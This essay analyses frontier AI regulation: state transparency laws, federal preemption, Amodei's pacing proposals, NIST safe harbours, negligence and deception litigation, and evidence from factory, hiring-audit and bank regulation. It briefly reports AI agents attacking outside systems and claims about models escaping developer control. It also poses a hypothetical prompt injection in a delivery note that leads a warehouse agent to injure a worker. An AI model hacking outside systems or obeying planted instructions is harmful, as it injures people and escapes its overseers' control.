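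Supporters of disclosure reply that governments must learn about the risks before they can write good rules. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, described the company's support for SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law as an earlier stage. He wrote that the risks were now clear and that it was time "to go beyond transparency". The assessment of vague frameworks supports his argument in one way, since its researchers could count the evasive phrases only because the companies had published the frameworks.

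The laws also require officials to report on what they receive. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report every year on critical safety incidents, and another state department must recommend whether to change which developers the law covers. New York's office will make its first report in January 2028 and can recommend changes to the law.

This reply is more convincing for the reports that companies publish with each model than for incident reports. California will combine the incident reports and remove the companies' names, and the definition of an incident is so narrow that companies may report very few. Legislators who read "no critical incidents" in 2027 won't know whether the models were safe or the serious problems fell outside the definition.

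### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can preempt, or override, state law, and SB 53 expressly gives way if it does. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to block state enforcement that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

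On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can direct government lawyers to sue, but it can't repeal a state statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested each federal move since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws.

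In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft proposal that would preempt state AI laws for three years and write some existing federal programmes into statute (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

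The case for one national rule is reasonable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, foreign and company rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that governments agree on the broad outline but differ on definitions and scope. A developer that must report the same incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California gains nothing from the difference. But both states now use nearly the same framework requirements, so complying with these two laws is less of a burden than the word "patchwork" suggests.

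The effect of preemption would depend on what Congress put in place of the state laws. If Congress preempted the state duty to follow a published framework without creating a federal duty, American companies' promises would be voluntary again in the United States for three years. The companies would still have to meet EU requirements for models they sell there.

Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026, so SB 53 still applied and RAISE was due to begin in January. Democrats were due to take control of both houses that month. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

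### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aeroplanes and called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. His proposal would make testing mandatory for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's accompanying framework (2026) also asked for outside evaluators and continuing disclosure of risks and incidents.

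He went further in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation based on five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the developers.
3. Evaluators must work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits must prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
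5. The government must be able to control the pace of development, including by blocking risky training.

These duties would address the main weakness of SB 53, because a developer could not remove them by editing its framework. They would also apply during development, when a model may already be dangerous inside the company. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

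The third principle is already moving from voluntary practice toward law, as the frameworks did. Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's and has begun working with them. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. If Congress now required these steps, they too would have become law within a few years.

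Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term means regulation that serves the companies it is meant to control. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also found a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

Sacks has a point about costs, because a company with billions in revenue can pay for auditors and resident evaluators much more easily than a new competitor can. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was also winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf drew a different conclusion, agreeing with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse and objecting to letting the industry police itself.

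The most damaging evidence for Anthropic is its own draft bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that the draft could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

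The November principles are harder to explain as self-interest. A waiting period would first slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and Congress could use a revenue threshold to exempt small developers, as California did. But the principles leave open details such as who chooses the auditors and how large the penalties are. Legislators weakened those details in SB 53 and RAISE, so Anthropic's position on them in a bill will be better evidence of its motives than the essay.

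## How courts, contracts and safe harbours give standards force

A voluntary standard can gain force even if no agency requires it. Judges use standards to decide whether a company was careful enough, and customers and insurers write them into contracts. Legislatures can also create a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from liability if it follows a named standard or practice.

### The NIST framework as a legal defence

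For AI, the named standard is usually the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023 for voluntary use. Its four parts are govern (making someone responsible for AI risks), map (working out where a system could do harm), measure (testing it) and manage (deciding what to do about the results). In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI with about 200 suggested actions. Neither document has a pass mark, and NIST doesn't certify anyone.

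A Texas AI act that took effect on 1 January 2026 makes the NIST profile part of a legal defence. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers its violation through feedback, testing, state agencies' guidelines or an internal review. The internal review counts only if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version of" the profile or with "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework".

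A company that follows NIST must therefore also have discovered the violation to use the defence. One that discovers it by testing can use the defence without following NIST. As worded, the defence doesn't require the company to fix the violation, though a court might be reluctant to excuse a company that did nothing.

Few companies are likely to need the defence. Most of the act's bans that apply to private companies cover only intentional wrongdoing, such as designing a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, and a company usually knows what it intended without an internal review. The act also presumes that companies used reasonable care. Only the attorney general can sue, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and up to $200,000 for one the company can't cure.

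The attorney general and then a judge would decide what "substantially complies" means. But NIST can change what the defence requires by publishing a new profile, whereas the FDA's rule on quality systems applies only the 2016 edition of ISO 13485. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the main framework. A similar revision of the profile would change the Texas defence without a vote in the Texas legislature.

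Colorado gave the NIST framework a larger role in 2024 but later removed that role. Its original AI Act required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a firm using such a system could demonstrate reasonable care with a risk management programme consistent with the framework. The act also gave a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed the framework or an equivalent.

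Colorado legislators postponed the start of the state's AI act from February to 30 June 2026, and the attorney general then promised not to enforce it that summer, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains. Elon Musk's xAI had sued to overturn the act, and the federal government had joined the case. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It mainly requires companies to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them, explain bad outcomes and offer human review where commercially reasonable. It has no NIST defence, and complying with it "does not constitute a defense to" breaking any other law. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, but not if the company broke the law knowingly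 or repeatedly.

A defence motivates only firms that expect to be sued. Texas offers one against a small risk, and Colorado removed its defence along with the duty of care. Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law gives companies a stronger reason to act, because it offers a defence to some private lawsuits over data breaches if the company's security programme reasonably conforms to a standard such as NIST's. It is unclear whether any company has used the Texas defence or whether the act has changed how companies test their systems.

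### A developer that skips a test its rivals run

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone is harmed as a result. Common industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a judge or jury can decide that the whole industry was careless.

The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a storm sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of bad weather, but neither tug had a working receiver. The trial judge thought that nearly all coastal tugs carried radios. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand found that only one company supplied radios to its tugs, but he held the tugs liable anyway because some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

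Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that runs warehouse machinery. Its four main rivals test whether attackers can control such agents through instructions hidden in ordinary documents. The developer skips this test to save three weeks. After release, an attacker hides an instruction in a delivery note, the agent follows it and starts a conveyor belt, and a worker loses a hand.

In Texas the developer probably hasn't violated the AI act, because it didn't intend any harm, so it wouldn't need the NIST defence. That defence covers only the attorney general's claims under the act, not a negligence suit by the worker.

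In a negligence suit, the worker's lawyers could point to the four rivals and to the NIST profile, which lists this kind of attack among its security risks. The developer might answer that the test wasn't worth the cost. Hand put that argument into a formula in a later case, where he wrote that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden *B* is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

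Suppose the test, including the delay, would have cost $600,000 and cut the expected number of serious injuries in the first year from 0.5 to 0.2. At $3 million per injury, it would have prevented $900,000 in expected losses, so skipping it was negligent. If the test would have cut the number only to 0.4, the benefit would have been $300,000, and the developer could defend its decision to depart from custom.

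Nobody knows these numbers in advance for a new AI system, so custom is more useful. If four competitors paid for the test, a jury could reasonably infer that it was worth the money. The inference is weaker if the competitors copied one another or ran the test only because their lawyers feared this argument.

The worker also has to prove that the test would have caught the flaw, which is hard when there are no results to examine. For many frontier tests, the worker may have no clear custom to cite, because companies' safety frameworks include different tests. The disclosures SB 53 requires should help plaintiffs learn what other developers do.

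Courts often let a jury hear evidence that a company broke its own internal policy, but the breach doesn't prove negligence. In New York, the breach can't count as evidence of negligence if the policy required more than reasonable care. This protects companies that set themselves high standards but makes those standards harder to enforce.

It is unclear whether any court has found a frontier developer negligent for skipping a test. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, may lead to an early negligence ruling. Its ten counts include negligence and gross negligence, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Fear of such lawsuits may already affect what companies test, but the best evidence of this would be their lawyers' advice, which companies rarely disclose.

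### When a safety claim becomes evidence of deception

A company can also be liable for describing its precautions falsely. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against deceptive business practices. Broadly, they must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. The claim has to be accurate even if the company had no duty to make it.

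Specific claims are the easiest to enforce, because courts often dismiss vague praise as "puffery". Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports on a proposed class action over how much use the top versions of Claude offered. A federal magistrate judge found the advertising "plausibly misleading" and let part of the case proceed. Customers can check a usage limit against what the company delivered much more easily than they can check a promise to develop AI responsibly.

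Florida is suing OpenAI over a vaguer safety claim. Its complaint, filed in June 2026, opens with a screenshot of the words "Built with safety in mind" from OpenAI's parental control policy, followed by "Not so", according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). In October, eight more states accused OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of them also want to restrict self-improving models unless the models can be shown to align with human values.

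The FTC has confirmed that it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas reportedly cover marketing materials, safeguards and incidents, so investigators could compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

In September Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. The state argued that the defendants had publicly endorsed this kind of restriction: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). If the lawsuit caused the pause,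 it did more than any framework's pause clause is known to have done. But the timing doesn't establish the cause, because OpenAI was also dealing with a series of incidents in which its agents attacked outside systems, and Altman had just backed a call to slow down. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November.

Deception law applies less easily to safety frameworks than to advertising. A parent may rely on a statement about child safety, but few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's policy on biological weapons. Investors may care more about such a policy, and a company that sells shares to the public can face securities claims if it misleads investors about it.

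Companies that promise to slow AI development together can also face antitrust suits. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit in which the plaintiffs say that such coordination may have harmed paying subscribers. Lawyers could therefore use the same statement to argue for a slowdown in one court and to challenge it as illegal in another.

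### The nonprofits' suit in San Francisco

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a court order to stop further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

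*Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a report from the small AI news site Bot Mutiny, lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control.

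The plaintiffs use the companies' warnings to argue that the companies knew about the danger. This theory doesn't depend on a broken promise. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

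The suit faces several obstacles. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a nonprofit can sometimes meet this test with the resources it spent responding to the practice it challenges. The judge could also decide that legislators should determine whether to halt an industry, and may doubt that warnings about future harm prove a nuisance today. The plaintiffs' evidence on the recent hacking incidents is stronger and could support a narrower order on testing or containment.

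Bot Mutiny found no response from the defendants and no ruling as of 13 November. It is unclear whether either has followed.

### Buyers, certificates and insurers

A buyer can make a voluntary standard binding by putting it in a contract. In 2017 the Pentagon began requiring contractors that handled sensitive information to meet a NIST cybersecurity standard, and it later had them report their own compliance scores. One contractor, MORSECORP, reported 104 out of 110, but an outside consultant later scored it at minus 142. The company corrected its score only after the government subpoenaed it, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

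The standard eventually had force because a contractor that makes false claims to the government can owe triple damages. But the contract term alone didn't secure the company's network. In November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in a programme that requires outside assessments for many contracts.

The government can write any terms it wants into an AI contract, whether or not they concern safety. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in contracts for large language models. A vendor that breaks these terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. The agency that buys the model makes the initial decision on whether the vendor has complied. A later administration could demand different terms.

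Private customers often ask for a certificate instead. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. An outside auditor checks the company against the standard, and the company can then show the same certificate to every customer. This costs the customer less than sending its own auditors.

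The auditor decides whether the company conforms to the standard, but the company pays the auditor and chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. A certificate is reasonable evidence that the company has procedures and follows them. It doesn't show that a particular model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on how often a model may fail. Counting certificates would show how widely companies have adopted the standard, but not whether they test more or have fewer accidents.

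Insurers have more reason to care about results, because they pay when something goes wrong. Cyber insurance shows how their conditions can bind. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's policy, alleging that the manufacturer had falsely claimed to require a second form of identification, besides a password, for access to its systems. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. An AI insurer could likewise ask about testing, and a developer that answered falsely could lose its cover when it needed to make a claim.

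Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. This may make some companies more careful, but an insurer that excludes a risk has no need to inspect it. Insurance is also a poor way to control catastrophic risks, for the reason Anthropic gave in its warning to investors. An insurer can estimate the cost of frequent small errors from past claims, but it has no such record for catastrophes that have never happened.

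Contracts can weaken a company's incentive to take care by shifting liability to someone else. For example, a software vendor might make its customer pay for any lawsuit over the software. Colorado's new law voids clauses that shift liability for a company's own discrimination in AI-assisted decisions, except when a customer used a vendor's software in ways the vendor hadn't intended. Companies can still insure against that liability.

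### The reward for promising less

A prosecutor can prove a specific safety claim false much more easily than a vague one, so deception law, like SB 53, gives companies a reason to promise less. Negligence law partly corrects this, since a developer can't excuse a careless release by saying it never promised to be careful, but it helps only when someone has been harmed and can prove the cause. Customers can also counter it by making specific commitments a condition of buying. Neither negligence law nor customer pressure gives developers much reason to be candid about catastrophic risks, and the San Francisco suit gives them a reason to say less.

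One advantage of Texas's defence is that it puts a company that tests its system and finds a violation in a better legal position than one that never tested. Colorado's 2024 act offered the same advantage only if the company fixed what it found, a condition Texas left out.

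## Do required risk processes reduce risk? Evidence from factories, employers and banks

The FDA's change control plans, the 2011 bank guidance and California's SB 53 all rely on firms to assess their own risks, write down their controls and follow them. When the law requires this, scholars call it management-based regulation, because the state tells firms to plan but doesn't prescribe the controls or the results. The best evidence on whether it works comes from factories that use toxic chemicals, with weaker evidence from employers and banks.

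### When planning duties should work

A government can instead prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter, or limit a result, such as the amount of pollution. Prescribing technology suits industries in which firms are alike and change slowly, while limiting results suits harms that the government can measure cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that planning duties make most sense where neither condition holds. One of their examples is food processing, where inspectors can't see bacteria and laboratory results may arrive after the meat has left the plant. Plants also differ too much for one set of equipment to suit them all, and the people who run a plant know best where contamination could get in.

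They also need a reason to act on what they know. Coglianese and Lazer model this as two decisions. A firm will plan voluntarily if the payoff it expects from carrying out the plan, *E(M)*, is greater than the cost of planning, *C*. Once it has a plan, it learns the actual payoff, *M*, and will carry out the plan voluntarily only if *M* is positive. What the state has to enforce depends on both:

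| Is planning worth its cost to the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the state must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act fits the second row. It requires factories to study how they use toxic chemicals and write a plan to use less, but doesn't require them to carry out the plan. A factory may not look for savings on its own if the search is expensive, but may act on them if the law makes it look. In one survey, about 80 percent of the factories said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

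Forcing firms to act on their plans can backfire if planning is optional. Suppose a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will save it $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the firm will discover a $2 million repair that benefits only the public, and that the state will make it pay, planning has an expected loss of $100,000 and the firm is better off not planning.

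Coglianese and Lazer think the situation in the last row is probably the most common, and it demands the most of the regulator. Early American experience with food safety plans was discouraging. The FDA could visit fish processors only once a year, usually to check one product line, and about half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years into the programme, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules. Meat plants had government inspectors on site all the time, but the inspectors generally lacked the training to judge a plan's quality and could only check whether the plant followed it.

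### How documents come to stand in for results

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what American employers did after Congress banned discrimination at work without explaining how to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers responded with written policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argues that judges gradually came to treat these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Employers had helped define compliance with the law that was supposed to regulate them. Such symbolic compliance need not involve bad faith, since the people who write the policies may sincerely believe in them.

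Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described a similar process in *The Audit Society* (1997). When auditors can't inspect all of an organisation's work, they inspect its system for controlling that work. The organisation then puts effort into records that auditors can check. A clean audit shows that the records are in order, but readers take it as assurance about the work itself.

The two accounts overlap. Coglianese and Lazer warn that a firm may leave out of its plan any hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find, especially if it would be expensive to fix. They add that firms may come to treat non-binding advice on writing a plan as binding, and so lose the flexibility the approach was meant to provide. But they expect conduct to improve if the regulator gets the incentives right. In Edelman's and Power's accounts, good documents can satisfy the people who would otherwise impose penalties,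 so the incentive never takes effect.

Both accounts predict plenty of plans, audits and compliance officers, so settling this disagreement takes a measure of results. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) provides one from 708 American workplaces over about three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the number of women and Black people in management, while making a particular person or committee responsible for progress did more. Some of the structures Edelman studied were therefore more than symbolic.

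### Fourteen states and 31,000 factories

During the 1990s, fourteen American states, including Massachusetts, required factories to plan how to reduce pollution and report publicly on their progress. Researchers could compare them with factories in the other states, which had no such requirement. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country. These plants had to report their toxic releases to the federal Toxics Release Inventory whether or not their state had a planning law.

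Reported releases were falling nationwide, so simply comparing releases before and after the laws in the fourteen states would have overstated the laws' effect. Bennear asked whether releases fell further at plants covered by the laws than at other plants. The analysis allowed for differences between the plants, for each state's other regulations and for its residents' environmental preferences.

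Plants under the planning laws cut releases by 30 percent more than the others, a difference of nearly 60,000 pounds, according to Stavins and Miller in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report on the grant that paid for the research. The covered plants were also more likely to change their processes to create less pollution in the first place, which was the purpose of the plans.

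This is the best evidence that a duty to plan can change results, but it doesn't isolate the effect of planning. The same laws required public progress reports, so managers may have cut releases to avoid looking worse than competitors. Stavins and Miller also report one overall difference without year-by-year figures, so it's unclear how long the gain lasted. A factory may find the cheap reductions when it writes its first plan and very little more by its fifth.

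The same project found a problem with the data. A plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount. For example, a plant might release 500 pounds each of two chemicals one year. The next year it reports 495 pounds of the first and nothing for the second, because its use of the second has dropped just below the threshold. Its reported releases fall from 1,000 pounds to 495, but if it still releases 500 pounds of the second chemical, the true total is 995. Stavins and Miller report that up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts may have come from plants dropping below the threshold.

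That probably doesn't account for the 30 percent. The federal thresholds applied in every state, so much of the error should cancel out in comparisons between states. The error would inflate the result only if planning laws gave plants an extra reason to get below the threshold. They may have, since a plant that used less of a chemical might escape the planning duty as well as the reporting duty.

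Another study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used the different dates on which states adopted their programmes and also found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution. But the results are less impressive for schemes that don't have the force of law. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, describe Bennear's work alongside three other studies:

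- Researchers surveyed 3,200 factories, some of which had adopted an environmental management system because a customer insisted. Those factories reported better energy use and recycling and fewer spills than factories without a system, but no difference on other measures. The managers were grading themselves.
- About 300 metal finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme in 1998 and could show large improvements since 1992. Many of the improvements came before the programme existed, and its own effect was limited at best.
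- Water quality in Boston's Charles River improved after federal regulators set a public goal for it. The researchers gave much of the credit to the inspections and enforcement that followed.

Coglianese and Nash conclude that effects range from clearly positive to nonexistent. Some participants at the conference where researchers presented these studies doubted that planning alone would ever persuade a firm to make a large capital investment. The factory result is consistent with that doubt, because a plant that uses less of a chemical also spends less on it. Required planning can help a firm find such savings, but it doesn't make expensive precautions profitable.

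### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for racial and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group. If a tool passes 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio, keep using the tool and still comply with the city's law.

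In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the researchers confirmed 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of these, 14 audits and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city.

The figures don't show that about 95 percent of these employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of people, so two employers can use identical software and only one of them may need an audit. An employer with no published audit might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the law, or might be hiding a bad result. It could also have emailed its notice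 to applicants, in which case the students would not have seen it because they did not apply. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

The researchers wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them. One said it used hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. That employer had changed its conduct more than one that published an audit and kept using its tools, but a count of audits would not include it.

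Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), said that many of the tools on the market fail the 0.8 test. Several of the auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers had a rational motive to withhold bad results, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio on a company's website could help rejected applicants win a much larger discrimination case.

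In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement of the law in its first two years "ineffective" (according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency responsible for enforcement. One caller was advised to complain to the employer (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

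The city checked 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. All 32 came from researchers' lists of companies that had published audits, so even a flawless check would have covered only employers that had chosen to disclose.

The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak defence, because the law's design and the city's methods would have hidden such evidence.

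Enforcement of Local Law 144 may get tougher. The city has given the agency more money and staff, and the agency's new commissioner has made algorithmic decision-making a priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). It is unclear whether the city has penalised any employer under the law.

Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, but it has done poorly at informing the public, as Coglianese and Lazer would predict. Publishing a bad result costs the employer money, while the expected penalty for silence is close to zero. The employer also often doesn't know its risks especially well, because the software vendor holds the training data.

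### How JPMorgan approved a model that halved its measured risk

Banks get far more supervision than New York's employers. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers can repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office had built the position in London. The office measured its risk by value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss it should not exceed on, say, 95 days out of 100.

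In January 2012, nine months after the federal guidance on model risk, the office's VaR helped push the whole bank over its VaR limit. The office was already developing a new model that would show less risk. The bank's independent model reviewers approved it at the end of the month, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' report *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

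JPMorgan's own task force, which also reported in 2013, found that the reviewers who approved the model had asked for only limited back-testing and had not analysed the results closely enough. The reviewers had noted that staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand and that this was prone to error. They approved it anyway, with a plan for the office to automate the calculation, but nobody checked whether the office had done so.

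To measure how much a rate had moved, one formula in the spreadsheets should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct answer was 10/105, or 9.5 percent, but the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8 percent. This made markets look about half as volatile as they were. The bank abandoned the model in May, when it disclosed the losses.

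Power's account fits this approval well. JPMorgan had independent reviewers, a written review and a list of improvements, but it recorded the weakness instead of fixing it. A defender of the guidance could answer that JPMorgan didn't follow it, since its reviewers' challenge was ineffective, and that the OCC had to order the bank to comply in 2013. Both views can be right, because a bank can produce most of the documents described in the guidance without following it.

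The loss also had causes other than the faulty model. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. Another of the bank's models had projected a yearly loss of $6.3 billion, close to the actual loss. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed that figure as "garbage". Better validation of the VaR model would have given managers one more warning when they were already disregarding many others.

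### Silicon Valley Bank's assumptions and its open findings

Silicon Valley Bank had exceeded its own long-term limit on interest rate risk on and off since 2017, and its long-term bonds lost value as interest rates rose. In April 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank changed its model to assume that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer, rather than changing its bond holdings.

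A simplified example shows why that helped. Suppose a bank's bonds lose 5 percent of their value for each percentage point that rates rise. Deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, and they gain more the longer they stay. If the bank assumes a gain of 2 percent per point on deposits of the same size, its calculated loss from a two-point rise is 2 × (5 − 2), or 6 percent. If it assumes that deposits will stay longer and gain 4 percent per point, the calculated loss falls to 2 percent, even though the bank owns the same bonds.

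The Federal Reserve found the new assumption poorly supported. Many of the deposits were recent, so the bank had little history to base it on, and rising rates usually make customers move their money sooner. In March 2023, the bank's customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day.

Examiners had found many of the bank's weaknesses. In late 2021 they issued six findings on how it managed the risk of running short of cash, and in May 2022 three more on the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit. They lowered its management rating that summer, and in November they issued a finding on interest rate risk. When the bank failed four months later, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had been preparing an informal enforcement action since the previous summer but had not finished it.

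The Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but it also concluded that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix problems quickly enough. The case suggests that examiners can find weak processes before a bank gets into trouble, but it also shows that a finding achieves little while the bank still has time to write an action plan. Supporters of the 2026 limits on supervisory criticism can argue that 31 findings diverted attention from the most important risk. Opponents can answer that several findings concerned that risk or the managers who were ignoring it, and that the problem was slow enforcement.

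### What the bank research can and can't tell

There is good quantitative evidence that supervision as a whole reduces risk. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the Federal Reserve's division of the country into twelve districts. Supervisors spend more hours on the largest banks in each district, so a bank of a given size gets more attention if the other banks in its district are small. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and more stable earnings than similar banks elsewhere, and did not grow more slowly or make less profit.

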